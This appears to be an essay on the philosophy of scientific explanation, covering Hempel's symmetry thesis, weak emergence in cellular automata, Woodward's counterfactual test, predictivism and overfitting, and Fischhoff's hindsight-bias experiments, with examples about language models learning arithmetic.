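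Whether syphilis explains paresis depends largely on the question. It is a good answer to why one brother has paresis and the other, who never had syphilis, does not. It doesn't explain why one patient with untreated syphilis developed paresis and another did not. An explanation must answer the second question to pass Hempel's test, but people who find Scriven's explanation satisfactory are probably thinking of the first.

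### When the laws give only probabilities

The 1948 schema covers only laws without exceptions. Many sciences have laws that give probabilities instead, so Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) added a second, inductive kind of explanation. In its simplest form, the premises are that a proportion r of all Fs are G and that a particular thing b is F. They make it probable to degree r, but not certain, that b is G. Hempel required r to be close to 1, so that the premises would still give good reason to expect the event.

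His main example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after treatment with penicillin. If 95 per cent of patients who receive penicillin recover quickly, that appears to explain his recovery. But some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin, and perhaps only 10 per cent of patients with such a strain recover quickly. If Jones had a resistant strain, his recovery was very likely given only that he received penicillin, but very unlikely given his strain as well. These premises can all be true together, whereas two valid deductions from true premises can never conflict in this way.

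To deal with this, Hempel required that an explanation use the probability for the narrowest relevant group to which the patient is known to belong. As a result, a statistical explanation can be acceptable at one time and not at another, as people learn more. The explanation of paresis fails either way, because a probability of 25 per cent is too low. Salmon disagrees and considers paresis a "quite telling" counterexample to the first claim once that claim includes statistical explanations.

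### Predictions that explain nothing

The second claim is harder to defend. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a sign that a storm is coming. If it were a law that a storm always follows, one could deduce the storm from the reading, but the reading would not explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Salmon also gives the example of the tides. Long before Newton, sailors could predict them from the position and phase of the moon without knowing why the two were connected.

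Hempel discusses a similar case from medicine. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, are an early sign of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots do not explain it. Hempel suggests that people may hesitate to call this an explanation because they doubt that the rule that fever follows the spots is really a law. Perhaps a doctor could produce the spots by injecting a little of the virus into the cheek, without causing the full disease. The rule would then have exceptions, and the argument would fail the fourth condition. The same reply works for the barometer, since anyone can make the reading fall by putting it in a chamber and pumping out some of the air.

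It does not work for the flagpole, a case that Salmon credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, long, and this deduction explains its length. We can also start from the shadow and deduce that the pole is 17.3 × tan 30°, or 10 metres, high, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Both deductions use the same law and meet all four conditions, so the flagpole is a problem for the schema itself as well as for the second claim.

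Hempel considers the same difficulty with a pendulum. Its period is t = 2π√(l/g), where l is its length, so a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. People accept that the length explains the period, but not that the period explains the length. Hempel thinks this may be because we can change the length and so control the period, while the reverse seems impossible. He finds this reason unconvincing, since we can also change the period by changing the length.

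This is Hempel's weakest reply. A pendulum swings more slowly on the Moon though its length is the same, and a pole's shadow grows as the sun sinks though the pole's height does not change. Salmon argues that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. The schema leaves out the direction of causation, and Hempel declined to add it because he did not think all explanations of this kind were causal.

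The schema also allows irrelevant premises. In another of Salmon's examples, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on some salt and puts it in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so one can correctly predict that this salt will dissolve. But the spell is irrelevant, because all other salt dissolves in water too.

Hempel defended only the first claim and left the second as an open question. Salmon agrees that no counterexample to the first is possible as long as the explanations are deductive, but he adds that this version asserts only that the conclusion follows from the premises. He regards the barometer and the tides as important counterexamples to the second. The first claim therefore gives a condition that every explanation must meet, but an argument can meet it without being an explanation.

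### An unfinished explanation of a capability

Suppose a new language model can add three-digit numbers, which smaller models of the same design could not do, and someone explains this by saying that the model had become large enough. The claim may be true, but on Hempel and Oppenheim's view it is an incomplete explanation, like the one about the burst tyre. Nobody could have derived the ability from it, because it gives no size at which the ability should appear. It would have fitted just as well if the ability had first appeared in a model ten times larger. A complete explanation would also include the other conditions, such as the training data and the length of training, and a law from which it follows that a model trained under those conditions can add three-digit numbers.

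An explanation can pass this test even if no one had these facts in time to make a prediction. Suppose researchers examine the network after training and find a mechanism that adds digits and carries the one. If they can deduce from this mechanism that the network will add correctly, they have explained how it does so, even though the mechanism did not exist before training. To explain why training produced the mechanism, they would need separate premises about the data and the training process. Someone who had those premises beforehand could have predicted that the mechanism would form.

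If the only evidence for the mechanism is that the model can add, the explanation is self-evidencing and may have little support. Researchers who can see the mechanism at work inside the network have further evidence for it. By contrast, a scaling law can support a correct prediction without explaining anything, just as the barometer can.

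## The view that explanation can succeed where prediction could not

An explanation passes Hempel's test if someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. But often nobody could have had the premises in time, or could have used them to make the prediction. Working out the result may take as many steps as the process itself, the facts that decide the outcome may become visible only when it happens, or there may be more possible outcomes than anyone can examine. People may still be able to explain such an event afterwards.

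### Processes with no shortcut

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in the 1960s. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and all the cells update at the same time. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. There are no other rules, so anyone who knows the starting pattern knows everything about the parts and their interactions.

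Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell next to it has more than two. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. We can therefore calculate that it will move 250,000 cells in a million steps without simulating each step.

The R-pentomino also has five live cells, shaped a little like the letter R. The first step is easy to work out by hand. The middle cell has four live neighbours and dies, the other four survive, and two dead cells come alive, which makes six. After that the pattern grows unevenly. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists 11 live cells after seven steps, 18 after eight and 11 again after nine. According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*,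 the pattern settles only after 1,103 steps, with 116 live cells, after which everything on the grid stays still, flips back and forth, or glides away for ever.

The philosopher Mark Bedau uses this pattern to illustrate weak emergence. His paper *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rule of change and its external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and any chance events. Simulating the system means applying the rule to its parts one step at a time. Conway's rule implies that the R-pentomino stops growing, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to simulate it.

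The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation can reach its result in essentially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, equates this with weak emergence. He imagines a calculator, much like Broad's archangel, that works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Unlike the archangel, which could not deduce the smell of ammonia at all, Bedau's calculator could deduce everything about the R-pentomino, but only by going through the steps.

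This definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, even if nobody has found it, so it is hard to prove that a property is weakly emergent. People can build a computer out of patterns in the Game of Life, so by Turing's result no general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever settle. But this doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular pattern. Bedau knows of no proof that the R-pentomino lacks one, and he rests his claim on experience with such patterns. Claims of strong emergence rest on similar evidence, namely failed derivations, but a mistake would matter less here because a new shortcut would only make the outcome easier to derive. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* raises a separate objection, that Bedau's definition also counts mere randomness at the large scale as emergence.

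Strictly speaking, a weakly emergent property is still predictable, because anyone with the rule and the external conditions can run the simulation first. Bedau accepts this but notes that some would not call it a prediction if one learns the outcome only by watching it unfold. It seems fair to call it a prediction when the simulation finishes before the event, as in weather forecasting. But if any reliable simulation takes at least as much time and as many resources as the event, the prediction comes too late to be useful. Training a neural network may be like this, since the surest way to learn what a training run will produce is to carry it out.

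### Predictions from a coarser description

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the exact result, but people rarely need it. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office with about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure in the room is still predictable, as it is in a gas tank.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for similar simplifications in cellular automata. They studied the simplest kind, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight states, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each state, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks,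 replaced each block with one symbol, and searched for a new rule for the symbols. They accepted a new rule only if it always gave the same result as running the original automaton and then grouping the cells.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Checking every case shows that three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. A long run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. A run of 99 will be 79 cells long after ten steps, whatever the cells around it do. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarser description captures this shrinking by grouping cells in threes and counting a block as 1 only if all three cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 1.

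Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, and they did not know whether the other 16 lack one or just need more computing power to find. The figure makes the automata sound more predictable than they are. Some of the coarser rules are about as complex as the originals, and one coarser version of rule 110 only reduces 64 block states to 63. Rule 110 is also the only rule they knew to be irreducible, and they could predict almost nothing about it, only that the sequence 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Their prediction for rule 146 is more useful, but nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

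The objection refutes the claim that nothing about an irreducible system is predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that a coarser description will answer the question someone actually has. How much can be predicted depends on the system. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life whose general outcomes are easy to predict. In one, a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, and every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few still or blinking remnants. In the other, survival and birth both require two live neighbours, and a random mess almost always spreads across the grid. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict these outcomes, although only a simulation will give the exact remnants or the exact mess. Conway's own rule has no typical outcome, and changing one cell at the start can change everything that follows.

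### Facts that appear only with the event

In a chaotic system such as the weather, the fact that decides the outcome may exist beforehand but be too small to measure until the event is close. In evolution, that fact may not exist yet. When bacteria become resistant to a drug, biologists can often read their genes and find the mutation responsible, but nobody could have found it before it occurred. Since Bedau counts chance events among the external conditions, a history of this kind can follow completely from its conditions even though nobody could have listed them all in advance.

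An unlikely event may also have a good explanation. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, someone puts a radioactive source near a device that will release a deadly gas if an atom decays, and a cat dies. On one causal account, the source explains the death even if decay was very improbable. It would not have explained the cat's survival, because the cat would have survived without it. Under Hempel's statistical model, the source would not explain the death, just as syphilis does not explain paresis.

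In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains ten language models with the same design, data and length of training, varying only the random seed. Three of them learn to add three-digit numbers and seven do not. The best forecast is that an eleventh model would have a 30 per cent chance of learning to do so. This estimate is rough, because ten runs are too few to rule out a true rate as low as 7 per cent or as high as 65 per cent.

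The researchers then go through the checkpoints of one successful run. In a checkpoint from before the model could add, they find a small group of parameters that carries a digit from one column to the next. They resume training from this checkpoint with those parameters fixed at zero and everything else unchanged, and the model never learns to add. When they instead fix an equally large group of other parameters at zero, it learns to add as before. They now have good evidence of what enabled the model to learn addition in this run, although nobody could have given it a better than 30 per cent chance of doing so beforehand. They would have to inspect the seven failed runs to learn whether the same mechanism was missing from them.

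This explanation does not improve the forecast for a run that has not started, because nobody knows which seeds will produce the mechanism. But it may help with a run already under way. If the mechanism is present at the same checkpoint, the researchers have reason to raise their forecast well above 30 per cent before the model can add numbers.

The researchers had the seed beforehand. Together, the seed, the data and the training procedure determine the result if the computer's arithmetic is exactly repeatable. But unless there is a quicker way to work out the mechanism from the seed, the researchers could have used the seed only by running the training.

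### Too many outcomes to examine

Sometimes each outcome is easy to derive, but there are too many to derive them all. According to LifeWiki, the R-pentomino is by far the most active connected shape with fewer than six cells, and all the others settle within ten steps. There are only 21 such shapes, ignoring rotations and mirror images, so a person could try them all and find the exception. But a ten-by-ten square has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting patterns, or about 10³⁰. Nobody will ever try them all, so some will surprise whoever comes across them, including some that take only a few steps to work out.

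Engineers have the same problem. A machine with 40 on-off switches has about a trillion settings, and testing them all at one per second would take almost 35,000 years. After a fault, the engineer knows which setting to study. The two computer networks that pass the same traffic back and forth are an example.

This is the weakest of the three reasons, because anyone who had asked about the right combination could have predicted the result. Engineers can also sometimes rule out every such loop without examining each combination, by proving that no message ever enters the same network twice.

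### Woodward's test: what would have happened otherwise

If an explanation need not have been able to predict the event, it has to meet some other standard, or any plausible story would do. The philosopher James Woodward's standard is that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with the height of a plant:

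Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ the amount of fertiliser, and U stands for unknown influences. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a plant that had received five litres less would have been about 10 centimetres shorter.

This equation is not a law of nature. It fails, for example, if the plant gets most of its water on the last day of the season. Hempel would have wanted a law, but for Hitchcock and Woodward the equation explains the plant's height as long as it gives roughly correct answers for some changes in water and fertiliser. They consider the explanation shallow. A theory of how plants grow would be deeper because it would still hold under many conditions in which the equation fails.

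The changes they mean are interventions, which alter one variable and affect the outcome only through that variable. Interventions give explanation the direction that Hempel's schema lacked. Cutting a flagpole in half halves the length of its shadow, but shortening the shadow by raising the ground it falls on doesn't change the pole's height. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. The "dissolving spell" also fails the test, because the salt would have dissolved without it.

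Hitchcock and Woodward also require an explanation to hold for every value close to the actual one. They imagine a doctored version of Galileo's law of falling bodies, built to give the right fall times for a few heights and wrong times for the heights between them. They compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. This requirement matters for explanations after the fact because it is easy to construct a formula that fits a handful of known results.

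Woodward's test does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the event, so the researchers in the invented example can pass it with what they learned from a finished run. But passing it requires answers about cases that may never have occurred, so an explanation has to do more than fit what happened. Someone who says only that a model could add because it "had become large enough" fails Woodward's test as well as Hempel's.

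### De Regt's test: seeing the consequences

The philosopher Henk de Regt focuses more on what a person can do with a theory. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they can use an intelligible theory to give an explanation of it that fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

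Suppose someone heats the gas in a sealed tank. A physicist who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can see at once that they will speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. A student who can only put numbers into the formula will get the right answer but may not know whether the pressure will rise or fall until they finish the calculation. In de Regt's view, intelligibility depends partly on scientists' skills, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

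de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of how a system will behave. He does not require the theory to be true, so scientists can gain understanding from idealised models. Nor does this ability have to come before the event that puzzled them. A physicist can acquire it from an explanation of yesterday's burst tank and use it on a tank that nobody has heated yet.

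The reviewer objects that just-so stories might also be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. De Regt's emphasis on prediction helps with this objection only if people check the predictions. His standard is looser about causes than Woodward's, since he accepts that a shadow can explain the height of a flagpole in some contexts. It is stricter in requiring that a person be able to see the consequences, and feeling that one has understood is not enough.

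### Whether a bare simulation is enough

Suppose someone runs the R-pentomino, saves all 1,103 steps, and offers the record to explain why the pattern stopped growing. Hempel and Oppenheim would have little reason to reject this explanation, since the result follows from the starting pattern and a general rule.

Woodward's test gives a mixed result. The record covers only one starting pattern, so it doesn't show what a different pattern would have done. Anyone who has the program can move one of the five cells and run it again, and can get an exact answer about any starting pattern this way. But they need a new run for each question, and they don't learn any general connection between the shape of a pattern and the time it takes to settle.

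The simulation fails de Regt's test for anyone who has to run it to learn even roughly what will happen. Bedau concedes much of this. He writes that such derivations are full of accidental detail, can be too unstructured for anyone to survey, and can obscure simpler explanations at a larger scale.

Bedau gives an example of what a simulation can leave out. Two patterns in the Game of Life each send out six evenly spaced gliders. One is an irregular jumble that does so by coincidence, and the only explanation is the history of its individual cells. The other contains a "glider gun", which releases a new glider every 46 steps. Someone who recognises the gun can tell, without running the simulation, that a seventh glider will follow if nothing disturbs the gun, and that the gun would have kept firing if something had destroyed the first six in flight. A full record of the cells exists for both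 patterns, but only the glider gun has an explanation that meets Woodward's and de Regt's standards.

A bare simulation contains every detail but does not separate the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones, so it falls short as an explanation on two views of how much detail to include. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, some philosophers think that more detail about a mechanism makes an explanation better, provided the detail is relevant. Michael Strevens argues for removing everything that makes no difference to whether the event occurs. The exact motion of a rock affects how a window shatters, for example, but many other motions would have shattered it too. For the jumble that emits six gliders, there may be very little to leave out.

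People can still use simulations to find and test explanations, as Bedau and his colleagues did with a model of evolution designed by the physicist Norman Packard. In the model, agents with inherited strategies search for food, and the strategies mutate when the agents reproduce. In early runs, populations did best when the mutation rate was just below a range of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Bedau's explanation was that a population has to balance keeping strategies that work against trying new ones. He found this explanation by looking back at finished runs, but it also held in new ones. If it was right, mutation rates that were free to evolve should move towards that range, and they did. The rates should also rise if a population suddenly needs new strategies. When the researchers scrambled every agent's strategy partway through a run, the rates rose, then fell again as the population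 recovered.

Repeating a neural network's arithmetic is a bare simulation too. It derives the output, and running a different input shows what the network would have done with that one. The researchers who found the mechanism for carrying digits can also predict that a model without it should still add 123 and 456 correctly, because no column needs a carry, but should get 128 plus 456 wrong.

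## The view that an explanation made afterwards must first predict something new

If a model without the carrying mechanism could still add 128 and 456, the researchers would have to change their explanation or give it up. Some philosophers think an explanation found afterwards deserves little trust until it has passed such a test. They allow that such explanations can be right, but argue that people who know the outcome can almost always find some explanation for it, so finding one is weak evidence that it is true.

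Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. But some materials gain weight when they burn. To save the theory, its defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, so a material gets heavier by losing it. But many other materials lose weight when they burn, and no other known substance had negative weight. If defenders can give phlogiston positive or negative weight to suit each result, the theory fits every case but can't predict whether a material will gain or lose weight.

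### From Whewell to Lakatos

Accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. William Whewell defended this view in the nineteenth century, when critics complained that scientists could adjust a hypothesis about invisible things to fit any data. He answered that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck, and so must be true.

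John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. The economist John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921 and explained why prediction seems to matter. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. Suppose one doctor predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure because she knows that it widens blood vessels, while another proposes the same thing after reading a trial's results. The first doctor's claim has better support, but only because both the physiology and the trial support it. Keynes would say that if she had merely guessed, guessing before the trial would have added no support.

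Karl Popper valued predictions because they can expose a theory to refutation. He thought that followers of Marx and Freud could explain any event in their field because they could always adjust the explanation afterwards. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, implied specific results that observation might have contradicted. Popper believed that no evidence, including a successful prediction, could make a theory probable. He thought only that scientists should keep a theory for the time being if it had survived a serious attempt to refute it.

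Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme keep certain central claims and change the assumptions around them when observations don't fit. Lakatos counted this as progress only if each new version of the theory also predicted some new fact, and as empirical progress only if some of those predictions came true. The claim that phlogiston has negative weight would not have met this standard, since it removed a difficulty without predicting anything new.

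### Ninety-nine coin tosses

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave predictivism its best-known example in 1988. Someone tosses a coin 99 times, with no visible pattern in the results. One person watches, recites the 99 results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person wrote down all 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 were right. Both have a theory that fits the same 99 results, but almost everyone would trust the second person more.

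The arithmetic supports them. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Suppose only one person in a billion can reliably predict tosses, perhaps by rigging the coin. After 99 correct predictions, the predictor is still about 6 × 10²⁰ times more likely to be such a person than to have been lucky. The person who recited the results has shown only a good memory, so their chance of being right about toss 100 is still about a half.

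The successful predictions in Maher's example are evidence of a reliable method, so the example does not refute Keynes. Philosophers use the term weak predictivism for the view that predictions matter because they are evidence of something else in this way. Strong predictivism, which has far fewer defenders, is the claim that prediction is better in itself, even for someone who already knows everything else relevant.

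Marc Lange changed one detail of the example in 2001. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both people expect the pattern to continue, most of us would trust them about equally, because the person who watched can see the pattern as well as anyone. Lange concludes that trust in a theory should depend on whether its parts belong together, so that the success of some is a reason to believe the rest. A list of 99 irregular tosses plus one more is an arbitrary collection, unless someone predicted it, in which case there is probably a connection that nobody else has noticed. Lange thinks people who build theories to fit known facts often produce arbitrary collections, but don't have to.

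### Old facts that a theory was not built to fit

Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory was built. This makes the support for a theory depend on when the fact happened to be discovered. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right rate in 1915. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that this should count as a novel success because Einstein had not used the fact to construct his theory. Historians dispute whether that is true of Einstein, but most predictivists have adopted the principle that evidence can count as novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Such evidence is called "use-novel".

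It is harder to check what a theorist used to build a theory than when a measurement took place. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the result, and then publicly "predicts" it. Predictivists can explain how she deceives people: she pretends that the experiment could have refuted her theory, when she had already adjusted the theory to agree with it. But a scientist can also tailor a theory to a known fact without realising it. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin add that a theorist's hopes and intentions seem to have nothing to do with whether the theory is true.

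John Worrall tries to avoid this problem by asking what the theory needed and not what the theorist had in mind. His example is the wave theory of light. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two narrow slits, bright and dark bands appear on a screen behind them. According to the theory, the distance between neighbouring bright bands is

s = λL / d

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L the distance to the screen and d the distance between the slits. The theory does not say what λ is for sodium light, so someone has to measure s to find out. If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 2 metres away and the bands are 2.36 millimetres apart, the wavelength is about 590 nanometres.

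The spacing of the bands is then no evidence that light is a wave, because any spacing would have fitted some value of λ. The spacing supports the value of 590 nanometres only if there is other evidence for the wave theory. But once λ is fixed, it cannot change for the next experiment. If the same light passes through a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide, the first dark band should appear about 11.8 millimetres from the centre of the screen. A measurement of 8 millimetres would be a serious problem for the theory, even if someone had made it years earlier and never published it.

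Many explanations of emergent properties could pass Worrall's test using evidence that already exists. Researchers who explain one surprising ability of a language model can test their explanation on existing models that they did not use to construct it.

The history of science doesn't show clearly whether predicting new facts persuades scientists more than explaining known ones. Stephen Brush studied several episodes, including the bending of starlight by the sun, and found that it usually made no difference whether a fact was new. He made an exception for Mendeleev, whose predictions of unknown elements helped win chemists over. Eric Scerri and Worrall dispute even that exception. Douglas and Magnus point out that in most of the famous cases a theory both predicted new facts and accounted neatly for old ones, so it is hard to tell which impressed people at the time.

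### Howson's urn

A stricter view is that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. The philosopher Ronald Giere defended this view in 1984, arguing that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

Colin Howson answered this view with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 620 of the draws are black, the obvious hypothesis is that 62 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, give or take 3 percentage points. The person formed this hypothesis entirely from the data and predicted nothing, yet the data support it very well.

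Deborah Mayo found the mistake in Giere's argument. A hypothesis built from data will fit them whatever they are, as he says, but it doesn't follow that the hypothesis would have fitted them even if it were false. If only 30 per cent of the tickets were black, 1,000 draws would almost never produce 620 black ones, and so would almost never lead anyone to the hypothesis that 62 per cent are black.

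Mayo thinks some hypotheses built from data deserve suspicion. One of her examples is a study that compared many aspects of how parents raised their infants, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. The study found several strong correlations. But if researchers test 100 pairs of unrelated things, and count a result as significant when chance alone would produce it one time in twenty, they should expect about five significant results. If they then explain those five, they are explaining relationships that don't exist.

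Howson's example works because people already have good reason to believe the model behind it. They know that the tickets are black or white and that each draw has the same chance of being black, so they need the data only to estimate that chance. Explanations of surprising abilities rarely start from a model that is so well supported.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting. A theory overfits when it follows the data so closely that it also fits the errors in them.

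Take six measurements of a quantity y, for x = 1 to 6:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

A fifth-degree polynomial has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all six points. The best straight line (the one with the smallest sum of squared errors) is roughly y = 0.04 + 1.003x. It has only two adjustable numbers and misses every point by 0.15 to 0.25. At x = 7, the line gives about 7.06 and the polynomial gives 3.9. At x = 8, the polynomial gives −15.6.

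Suppose that the true relation is y = x and that the rest is measurement error. The errors are then +0.2, −0.2, +0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, and the true value at x = 7 is 7. The value of the polynomial at x = 7 depends on the six measurements as follows:

6y₆ − 15y₅ + 20y₄ − 15y₃ + 6y₂ − y₁

With perfect measurements, the formula would give exactly 7. But it multiplies the error in each measurement by as much as 20, and here the multiplied errors add up to −3.1, so the answer is 3.9. The line averages the errors, so they largely cancel. The polynomial is less reliable because it fits every error as if it were part of the trend.

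An explanation of six measurements can be tested without taking a seventh. Someone could hide the last two points and fit curves to the first four. A straight line fitted to those four gives 4.95 and 5.91 for the hidden points, close to the actual values of 4.8 and 6.3. A cubic that passes exactly through all four gives 1.8 and −4.8. The hidden points are old data, but they are a fair test of both curves because neither was built to fit them.

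Another way to detect overfitting is to penalise a curve for its adjustable numbers. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log Pr(data | best curve) − k

The first term is the logarithm of the probability of the data if the best-fitting curve of that type is true, and k is the number of adjustable numbers. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, the polynomial's first term is about 2.4 higher than the line's, but its four extra numbers subtract 4, so the line has the better score. If the instrument were ten times as precise, the polynomial would have a much better score, because a straight line could hardly miss the points by 0.25 when the measurements are accurate to 0.025. The data would then be evidence that the trend is not linear.

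Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can see both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if we don't know how they built their theories, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit, and we have no such reason for Annie. In another of their examples, a woman measures her desk and then concludes that it is about 150 centimetres wide. Her conclusion accommodates data she already had, but that is no reason to doubt it.

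Akaike's score works for curves, but most explanations made after the fact are not curves. Nobody can count the adjustable parts in a story about why a bridge fell or a market crashed, because the person telling it may have tried and dropped a dozen other stories first. Douglas and Magnus also point out that the score applies only under certain assumptions, and that it helps much more with finding a pattern in data than with choosing a theory to explain it. They think successful predictions remain valuable for this reason.

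The same problem arises in neural networks. Douglas and Magnus describe an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, in which a network learns to tell rocks from underwater mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can store the right answer for every echo it was trained on, and it will fail on new ones. Size alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because many networks large enough to store all their training examples still do well on new ones. Some memorise the examples first and learn the general rule only much later, which researchers call grokking. The usual check is to test the network on examples it has never seen.

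### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hempel held that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. To apply this standard after the fact, people who know the outcome must judge what they would have expected without knowing it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people do this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

His participants were students in Israel. In the first experiment, they read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said how the event had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of them were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the information in the passage. For the war, the average estimates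 of one set of students were:

| Ending | Group told no ending | Group told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who were told of an ending rated that ending as more likely than people who were not told of it, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

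The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from one to seven. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. So the ending changed which facts seemed to explain it, and each group could find an explanation for its ending, even though most of the endings had never happened.

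In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely, on average, than students who really did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending would answer. Those who knew an ending guessed that others would rate it 8.7 points more likely than did those who had not been told it.

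Fischhoff acknowledges that it can be reasonable to change an estimate after learning the outcome. If two of four similar wars had ended in a Gurkha victory, a Gurkha victory in a fifth would be a good reason to raise the estimate from 50 per cent. The mistake is to believe that one would have given the higher figure all along. He thinks this makes it harder to learn from events, because people who don't notice that they were surprised see no reason to change their ideas.

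### Whether the experiments hold up

The record of direct replications is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average d of 0.60. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. At 0.60, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73 per cent of those who don't. The same team also repeated a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge the results of scientific experiments, and found an average d of 0.40 with 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

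The other two replications failed. *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues' preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The effect across all comparisons combined was only d = 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed 2024 replication by Pinto. It too looked at symptoms of depression and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two studies may not be independent.

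Fischhoff is more confident in his review of later work, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He reports that psychologists have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend heavily on the people and the task.

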